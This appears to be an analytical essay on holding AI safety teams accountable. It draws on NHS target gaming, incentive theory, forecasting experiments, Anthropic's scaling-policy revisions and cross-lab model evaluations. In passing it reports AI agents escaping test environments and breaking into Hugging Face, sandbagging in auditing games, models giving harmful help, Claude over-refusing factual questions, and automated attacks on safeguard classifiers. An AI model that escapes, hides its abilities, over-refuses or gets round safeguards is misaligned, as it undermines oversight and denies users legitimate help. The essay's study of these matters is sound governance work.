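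In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any records, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

Nobody knows how common such practices were, because nobody systematically audited the figures. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Exposure didn't always stop misreporting. Inspectors had named Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet its control room staff manually changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

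Propper and colleagues also found some manipulation, with hospitals suspending or removing patients from waiting lists, but no sign that this had harmed patients' health. That finding is compatible with Bevan and Hood's cases, because twenty-five people losing their sight would not show up in national death rates. Cases gathered from scattered inquiries also cannot establish the total harm. The fairest reading is that the regime produced large, real gains and also did harm that nobody measured properly. It had a rare advantage in that its measure, the time patients spent waiting, was close to what the public wanted to improve.

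Two subtler kinds of gaming, both familiar from Soviet industry, are likely wherever a target lasts more than a year. In the ratchet effect, managers avoid beating a target by much because they expect their superiors to base the next target on this year's result. A safety team would be tempted to do the same if its company set goals from one year to the next, as Anthropic's published goals might allow. In the threshold effect, people who are beating the target let their performance slip towards it. If a company requires its model to refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests, its staff may neglect the remaining 5 per cent, which could include the most dangerous ones.

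### Why rewards pull effort away from unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks. In the simplest version, the employee spends effort *t*₁ on a task the employer can measure and *t*₂ on one it cannot. The tasks are equally tiring, so the cost of effort depends only on the total, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). The employer pays a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured work.

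An extra hour on either task is equally tiring, but only the measured task earns the employee *b* for it. Even if *b* is small, the employee therefore spends every working hour on the measured task, and stops when the fatigue from another hour would offset *b*. A larger bonus makes the employee work longer, but all the extra time goes to the measured task.

To get both kinds of work, the employer has to make an hour on each equally rewarding. It cannot pay a bonus for the second task, which it cannot measure, so it cannot pay one for the first either. It therefore does best to pay a fixed salary and rely on the work people will do willingly without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing.

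The extreme result comes from the assumption that the tasks are perfect substitutes. Real employees care about some of their work for its own sake, and may have time to spare. English hospitals responded to the targets by treating more patients, rather than only shifting a fixed amount of effort between tasks. Propper and colleagues suggest that a prominent target can also work as a shared mission when nearly everyone agrees that performance is poor. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the distortion than to its size. It predicts that ambulance trusts would improve on category A calls but not on others, which is roughly what happened.

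In a safety team, the measured task might be raising a model's score on a known test of dangerous behaviour, while the unmeasured task might be looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A bonus for raising the score would draw researchers away from looking for new dangers. Adding more measures does not solve the problem, because Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that incentives distort effort whether there are a few good measures or many poor ones. A company could instead assign the two tasks to different staff. Those who run standard tests could have targets, while those who look for unknown dangers could have a fixed salary, a budget and colleagues who read their work.

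### Answering for method or for accuracy

If rewarding results distorts the work, a board might prefer to ask staff how they reached their conclusions. Most laboratory research on decision-making supports this. In those experiments, people who expected others to judge them only by results were more likely to stick with failing investments and reasoned less carefully. People who had to justify their method tended to think more deliberately. But nearly all of these experiments took place in a single session, used stable tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew, and gave participants little chance to learn from a bad result.

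Intelligence agencies work under very different conditions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, pointed out that politicians blame the agencies for both false alarms and missed warnings, even though the events may be impossible to predict. This blame encourages symbolic bureaucratic reforms. Tetlock and Mellers proposed measures of accuracy that opposing political camps could trust, so that an agency would not have to change its methods after each embarrassment.

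They and three colleagues later tested whether people forecast better when they answer for accuracy or for method. The experiment ran for ten months from August 2014, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants, most of them with postgraduate training, could give probabilities for up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile before June 2015. Everyone received the same 90 minutes of training. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to answer for their accuracy, their method, or both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams.

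Participants who were held accountable for their method received a score out of 100. Half of the score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful the participants' written reasoning was.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

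| What participants answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often a reader changed a forecast after seeing their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Those held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead over the method group grew during the season, which suggests that they were learning from their results. But the gap was small, and it was only just statistically significant when measured for individuals rather than group averages. Individuals held accountable for both accuracy and method did about as well as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

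People who had to answer for their method wrote more persuasive reasoning. When readers changed a forecast, the new one was better 85 per cent of the time, and the changes helped about equally whichever group had written the reasoning. A safety team's job includes convincing managers, so a team that made accurate predictions but couldn't explain them might lose the argument over a release.

The experiment gives some reason to hold safety staff accountable for results as well as method, but its conditions were well suited to learning from results. Every question had a definite answer, and participants held accountable for accuracy received a new score about three times a month. Safety staff can get similar feedback on ordinary faults, but they get almost none on catastrophes.

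### What thirty clean releases prove

Suppose that each new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a good safety team has reviewed it, and a 2 per cent chance if a poor team has. Each release is twice as risky with the poor team, which a board would want to know. If the company releases 30 models and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe altogether is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, with the good team and 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent, with the poor one.

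A board with no idea which team it had would start by giving each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. After 30 clean releases, the chance that the team is good would be 0.740 ÷ (0.740 + 0.545), or 58 per cent, by Bayes' rule. The board would have learned very little from what may be years of work. To become 95 per cent sure, it would need about 290 clean releases in a row, and even a good team would have only about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that.

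Failure is not much more informative than success. The chance of exactly one catastrophe in 30 releases is about 22 per cent with the good team and 33 per cent with the poor one. A board that sacked its safety team after the catastrophe would have about a 40 per cent chance of sacking the good team.

Ambulance response times are far easier to judge because there are so many calls. If a service answers 10,000 category A calls, chance will rarely move its score by more than one percentage point, so an inspector can easily tell a score of 75 per cent from one of 70. Surgery lies in between. Bevan and Hood note that with death rates of about 2 per cent, one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year, and there is anecdotal evidence that surgeons respond to published rates by avoiding high-risk patients. A safety team held accountable only for catastrophes would have a similar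 reason to block any model it was unsure about.

### Four substitutes and how staff could game them

A board that wants to judge results therefore needs to measure something that happens more often than catastrophes but has some connection to them. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators like dials, which can be read directly, and those like tin openers, which only show where to start asking questions. Most measures of safety work are tin openers. A board can use them to decide what to investigate, but would be unwise to tie a large bonus to any of them.

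The most obvious thing to count is near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did not, such as an agent getting out of its test environment and going no further. OpenAI had at least two such warnings, in late May and on 27 June, before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a falling count can mean either that the work has become safer or that staff have stopped reporting. Staff will report less if managers reward a low count, and will add trivial reports if managers reward a high one.

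A better measure is the share of near misses that staff report. An outsider could read a random sample of logs and find, say, 20 near misses. If staff had already reported 12, the reporting rate would be about 60 per cent. Staff could still game this by arguing about what counts as a near miss, so someone else should write the definition. Managers would also have to avoid punishing the people who report. In 2000 St George's, an NHS trust in London, twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and chose to suspend the programme. Bevan and Hood warn that under a harsh target regime, honest organisations like this learn that they are penalised for honesty and start to behave like the others.

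A board has much more control over the numbers when it tests the team with planted faults. For example, someone outside the team secretly switches off a monitor, or trains a hidden bad behaviour into a test copy of a model, and records how long the team takes to notice. Rival teams could also compete to find the same faults. The board can learn far more from 30 planted faults than from 30 releases. A team that finds 80 per cent of planted faults on average has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least 20 out of 30, while a team that finds half of them on average has only a 5 per cent chance.

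The weakness is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. A team can learn the planter's style and look for that, much as a school can teach to the test. It can also raise the alarm about everything, so the board has to count false alarms as well. If the target is detection within 48 hours, people will argue about when the clock started, as they did over ambulances, so the person who planted the fault should keep the time. To counter gaming, Bevan and Hood propose making the monitoring unpredictable. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. Staff could likewise know that somebody plants faults without knowing when, where or how many.

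A third measure, based on the lesson of the forecasting experiment, would have the team write down probabilities for specific events before each round of tests or each release. For example, it might estimate how likely it is that outside testers will get past the safeguards within 30 days, or that an agent will try to reach the internet during training. After a year the board would have dozens of forecasts to score, and could see whether things the team called unlikely kept happening. Under the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they actually believe.

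The team can still choose easy questions, or word them so loosely that the answer is open to dispute. It can also influence the answers, since a team that has forecast no serious faults will score better if it does not look hard for them. To prevent this, the board could have outsiders set the questions, decide the answers and make their own forecasts for comparison. Even then, the board would learn almost nothing from the score about the forecast that matters most, the chance of a catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 per cent, a team that says 2 per cent has an expected Brier score only 0.0002 worse than one that says 1 per cent. Good forecasts of common faults are fairly weak evidence of good judgement about rare ones, which may have different causes.

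Faults found after release are the closest of the four to real harm. Users and outside researchers find them, so the team does not control the search, and the board could ask which test should have caught each serious fault. A raw count would be misleading, because more people look for faults in a popular model. The board would need to allow for how much the model was used and how hard researchers had searched. It would also have to wait, perhaps for many months, and by then the company may have replaced both the model and the staff who reviewed it.

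Companies could game this measure and make the public less safe by restricting researchers' access, settling complaints privately, or classing serious faults as minor, much as ambulance trusts decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening. An outside body should therefore receive the reports and grade their severity. The reports would still cover only released models. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released, so for such models a board would have to rely on near misses, planted faults and forecasts.

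## Anthropic's scaling policy: from conditions for stopping to published goals

A company can also state in advance what would make it stop training or releasing models, so that nobody has to wait for results to hold it accountable. Anthropic did this in September 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release more dangerous models until it had safeguards to match. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward them.

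### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its models at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to give an attacker much help. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with the risk from people using search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test of whether it could gather resources and survive without human help.

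Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to be able to protect it from theft by criminals and terrorists. Before releasing one, it had to have experts attack the safeguards, and the experts had to fail to get any help from the model that would significantly enable a catastrophe. If a model became too capable for its safeguards, the company would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

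Staff would test for the next level at least every three months, and whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute measures computing power but also counts improvements in training methods. The tests would give a warning while there was still a sixfold margin of effective compute before the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5.

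Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, but only in consultation with governments.

This made the safety function accountable for meeting a specific condition. Anyone with the test results could have checked whether a model had triggered the warning, whether the safeguards were ready and whether training had stopped. Anthropic encouraged this reading. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of Anthropic's own policy. But Anthropic wrote the condition, ran the tests and kept the results. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust,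 which Anthropic describes as an independent body meant to keep the company accountable.

### Late tests and a missing definition

Anthropic published version 2 in October 2024, along with a review of how well it had followed version 1. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses. Staff finished the latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and staff did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most.

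Such a list was possible only because the policy set definite rules, such as a deadline that could be missed by three days. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It had sensible reasons, since the short interval had forced teams to rush and nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to guarantee a margin. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was still far from a dangerous threshold. This suits a field in which tests go out of date quickly, but outsiders can check a score more easily than they can judge an argument.

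A more serious dispute concerned level 4. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define that level, along with tests to warn of it, before it trained a level 3 model, so that it would always have written down its next stopping point before reaching it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain thresholds for level 4, but the policy lacked the detailed warning tests the company had promised.

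The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the decision to drop the promise to 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. In mid-May, Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that attackers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model.

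Outsiders could not stop either change, but they could compare the old text with the new. Obsolete caught the broken promise because the 2023 wording was public and specific.

### What version 3 dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, dated 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

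The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

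Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It already had competitors when it wrote the 2023 footnote, which was meant to prevent this kind of reasoning.

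Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and the research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest of its own security levels was not currently achievable. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

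Of these problems, the ambiguity harms accountability most. If the people running the tests cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, an outsider with the same results cannot show that they should have stopped.

### Should a safety promise be revisable?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had defended revisable commitments shortly before joining Anthropic full-time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explained that nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents at existing plants, whereas AI companies face a much wider range of dangers, many from systems that nobody has built yet. Mature methods for managing these dangers could take decades to develop, so he wanted companies to publish rough commitments, try them out and improve them, as they do with products. He suggested that critics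 look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open.

Anthropic does well on the first of these tests. It revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026, and in two of those revisions it tried to define when AI has automated AI research. But the number of revisions does not show whether a standard has become stricter or looser.

Karnofsky's later argument, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is that staff can describe a danger more frankly if doing so does not automatically halt the business. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop training. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.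 Bevan and Hood had a similar worry about English hospitals, which learned under a harsh regime that candour hurt them.

He also argues that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. The level 3 standard led Anthropic to build better classifiers, AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. But the security that people expected level 4 to require seemed so hard to achieve that staff could only try ideas that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope for more time.

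Critics reply that a company can't be held to a promise it is free to rewrite. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in response to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he still wanted Anthropic held accountable for making the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that people had relied on these promises when making important decisions.

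Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but says the policy always allowed for revision if rivals did not make similar commitments. That description fits version 2 better than version 1. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, whereas version 1 had a narrow emergency exception. He also points out that the rewrite took about a year of effort, so the company could hardly change its policy at will. But the work was done inside Anthropic, and the people who had relied on the promise had no say in it.

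Both sides have a point. A bad rule can distort safety work, and revising it honestly is better than quietly evading it. But honesty alone does not restrain the company. If Anthropic can report a serious danger and carry on, someone outside the company needs the power to make it stop.

### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a public list of goals with target dates and a log of progress. *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the wording of old goals, so readers can see what the company changed. By December 2026, Anthropic had closed five of the goals it set in February, including one about Claude's constitution, a public document describing how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave.

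| Goal | Original deadline | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; it later moved one project's next deadline from May to September |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Done; it chose not to set a follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
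| Automate the search for ways past its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |

The log includes some failures. For the constitution goal, Anthropic admits it tested its arguments about Claude's behaviour less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. That could mean the data were clean or the check was poor. Anthropic could have tested the check by planting bad examples and seeing whether it caught them.

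Anthropic has not replaced this goal, so the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Yet under the policy, roadmaps are supposed to cover four areas, including alignment. The timing is awkward because Anthropic says in the same roadmap that it is plausible AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

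*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on Anthropic but that the goals are not hard commitments. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews to provide enough pressure. These consequences matter to employees, but managers control most of them and can also decide that a goal no longer matters.

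### Did Anthropic meet its red-teaming goal?

The last goal in the table is the easiest to examine, because Anthropic published figures for it. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. In February it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all the participants combined at defeating its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic compared its automated system with human bounty submissions on eight questions, each against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

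Luck probably doesn't explain this result. If the system and the best human were evenly matched and the 24 contests were independent, the chance of the system winning at least 23 would be about one in 670,000. The contests were probably not independent, because a trick that defeats one generation of a classifier may also defeat the next. If each question counts as a single contest, the system clearly won at least seven out of eight, which would happen about 3.5 per cent of the time between equals. This is much weaker evidence against luck, but still fairly good.

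An outsider can therefore be reasonably confident that Anthropic built something effective, but not that it met the goal as written. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covered only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question also doesn't show that the system can match everything hundreds of people find between them, which matters because a defender has to close every gap. Anthropic itself judged that its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", but did not explain in its update who scored the attacks or whether the system had learned from the human submissions. It plans to publish a fuller account, which could settle some of these questions.

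Meeting the goal lowers the risk only if Anthropic fixes the weaknesses the system finds, which the goal did not require. The system could also help an attacker who stole it. A goal that measured the risk more directly would set a minimum time for a skilled outside team to get past the current classifiers, and would have the team try again after each round of repairs. In February, Habryka estimated that getting past them took about ten hours for basically any model, though he said he had not studied the question much. If independent testers found that the time had risen from ten hours to several hundred, that would be much better evidence of safety than the system outperforming the bug bounty.

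### What the board and the Trust can do

Anthropic has to discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the policy, each report must cover all the models the company has released and some it uses only internally. For each danger, staff describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk, and list where the company departed from the practices it described in the previous report.

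That last requirement may be the most useful. Karnofsky recalls that when staff proposed weakening a safeguard that Anthropic had described in a 2025 report, colleagues often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next report. Expecting to explain a change seems to have made people more careful, even though nobody had forbidden it.

The policy gives the main decisions to executives:

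| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a risk report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both receive it afterwards |
| Go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks | The same two executives | Both must approve the report |
| Change the policy | The same two executives propose the change | The board approves it after consulting the Trust |
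| Change a roadmap goal | Not specified | Both receive the roadmap |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Trust have a veto when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that stopping alone would achieve little. But the policy does not specify who decides whether that argument played "a major role", and executives could avoid a vote by giving other reasons.

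Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Without such a request, an outside review is required only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic also relies on its staff to object if the public version is misleading. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to a completely unredacted report. In July Anthropic reduced this group to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

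The policy sets no penalty for a missed goal. The board can question the executives or, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive. The Trust's strongest power is appointing some of the directors. It was due to have appointed three of the five by November 2024, but Obsolete found only four directors listed in May 2025. Choosing directors is also a slow way to respond to a missed deadline. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover whether the risks were acceptable, and the company could pass it after missing every goal, as long as it reported the misses properly.

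Anthropic has announced that it confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling its shares to the public. Neither its policy nor its roadmap gives shareholders a say in safety decisions, but US securities law lets investors sue a listed company over false statements that matter to the value of its shares. An announcement that the company has completed a safety goal could be one such statement. A court could then examine evidence that Anthropic now judges alone. But the court would be protecting investors from losses rather than the public from dangerous models, and a listed company's lawyers have a reason to prefer goals that nobody can prove the company missed.

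## Managed competition: rival teams testing the same model

Anthropic grades its own safety goals, and outsiders have little to compare the grades with. Under managed competition, a second team would work on the same model, so a board could compare the two teams' results. City governments used managed competition for services such as rubbish collection long before AI companies tried versions of it on their models.

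### Bidding for city work

In the 1990s Stephen Goldsmith, the mayor of Indianapolis, let private firms and the city's own employees bid for the same work. In the Manhattan Institute's *New Hope for Cities*, he described this as breaking up a municipal monopoly. He first had to find out what the city was spending, and none of the department heads he asked knew how much it cost to fill a pothole.

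The city encouraged its workers to bid and helped them with the paperwork, according to *Stephen Goldsmith transformed how cities should operate* in Calgary's Business. Workers who won could also negotiate a share of the savings. If they did the job for less than their bid, they typically kept 10 to 25 per cent of the difference, *The Service Secret* reports. Rubbish collectors each took home an extra $1,750 in the first year of such a deal. Goldsmith exempted the police and fire departments from bidding.

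By the end of 1995 he had cut more than 1,025 of the city's 4,416 jobs. About a fifth of those cuts were layoffs, and the other workers went to contractors, found other jobs or retired early. Some services became cheaper. Vehicle repair costs fell by 29 per cent and repairs got faster, according to Time's *City Boosters*.

The total savings are less certain. A critical column in The Spokesman-Review, drawing on work by Daniel Mullins and Kurt Zorn of Indiana University, says the administration sometimes claimed to have saved $92 million and sometimes $200 million. The column also says the city handed 76 services to contractors, while Calgary's Business counts 75 services put out to tender. These counts can't both be right, because city workers won some of the bids.

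Some of the savings also came out of workers' pay. The city's mechanics gave up their raises because they feared private companies would underbid them, and then narrowly won the repair contract. CUPE, a Canadian public employees' union, objected that the Indianapolis model forces workers to undercut themselves and the services they provide.

San Diego had a different problem, because city employees had won every bid by the time SDNews reported on proposals to reform its programme. The City of San Diego's *Managed Competition* describes bidding as a way to find out whether a contractor could do a job more economically and efficiently than city staff without lowering its quality. The city put four functions through the process. The proposed reforms included fewer steps and a financial reward for the employees affected. Perhaps the employees were better, but private firms that never win will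 eventually stop bidding, which would end the competition.

Safety teams would have to compete on what they find rather than on what they charge. A city can count repaired trucks and choose the cheapest acceptable bid, but an AI company that chose safety testers this way would favour the team that planned the least thorough testing. Indianapolis also left out its police and fire departments, so its experience offers no evidence about services that succeed largely by preventing harm.

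### Planted flaws and exchanged tests

Anthropic ran a competition of this kind in 2025, when Samuel Marks and colleagues had separate teams search for a flaw deliberately trained into a model. The organisers of such a game know the right answer, so they can tell a team that missed the flaw from a team that had nothing to find. The search can be very hard. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly at first and two in a second phase.

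In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each company ran its own tests on models that the other already sold, and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not block the other's tests. The companies published their results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own.

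| | Anthropic tests OpenAI's models | OpenAI tests Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main weakness | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |
| Main strength | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude kept to its instructions when a user tried to override them |
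| Source of error | Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and two OpenAI models often misused them | An automatic grader failed some safe answers, more often Claude's |

It is hard to show that either company found a flaw that the other had missed. OpenAI wrote that its own tests had already given similar results for its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities. It did find some of the subjects new, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders or drift into spiritual talk during a long conversation. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models, but in its closing remarks it mentioned only broad areas such as robustness and following instructions.

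The exchange was more useful to the public. Readers learned from a competitor that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would give detailed help with making drugs or planning attacks, often after a single direct request, if the test's background instructions encouraged them to cooperate. A company has little reason to publicise such a finding about its own product. However, the two companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and this also gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording.

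The scores are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because each company had designed some of its tests around its own models' faults. OpenAI's testers, for example, had written one set of conversations while attacking particular models, and then replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, but it may have had weaknesses that those conversations did not test. Anthropic had likewise written some of its scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

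No release depended on the results, since all the models were already on sale. Anthropic expected exchanges like this to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, but wanted more standard tools.

### Attempts at a repeat in 2026

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, called in July 2026 for rivals to review one another's models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). In September he proposed more specifically that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies each let competitors test a model before its release and raise the alarm if they saw cause for concern. Musk said his rivals had not agreed (La Tercera, *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*).

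OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a more modest contract earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that paying developers use, and kept none of the other's data. The contract would not have covered unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

Accounts differ on what happened next. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, places the near-agreement in the recent past, whereas Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes ongoing talks. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors based on second-hand reports, says the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons after their lawyers had started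 on the contract. Ehsan's later account fits The Information's headline better than Mint's does, so the 2025 exchange probably remains the only one of its kind between the two companies.

### What a second team adds

Suppose two teams search the same model and each catches 60 per cent of its flaws. How many they catch together depends on whether they miss the same ones. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84 per cent.

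In practice, a flaw that is hard for one team to find is often hard for the other. A correlation describes how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if one team's miss tells us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. With a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss a flaw is

0.4² + *r* × 0.4 × 0.6.

If *r* is 0.5, this comes to 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28, and the teams together catch 72 per cent. The second team adds 12 percentage points instead of 24, and would add nothing if *r* were 1.

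A board can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with 6 on both lists. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, A has found about 60 per cent of them (6 out of 10), so the total is about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves about 4 undiscovered.

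The same figures give a rough grade for each team. A caught 60 per cent of what B found, and B caught 50 per cent of what A found. This helps a board judge whether a team found few flaws because the model is safe or because the team searched carelessly. If one team reports nothing and its rival then confirms five serious flaws, the board knows to question the first team.

With such small numbers, though, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the two lists had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, the estimated number of unfound flaws would have been 7, and if they had shared 7, only about 2. People may also disagree about whether two reports describe the same flaw.

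Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they make the estimate too low. The table below assumes a model with 100 flaws and two teams that each find 60 of them.

| Correlation between misses | Flaws on both lists | Flaws found in all | Estimated number unfound | True number unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 84 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 72 | 3 | 28 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

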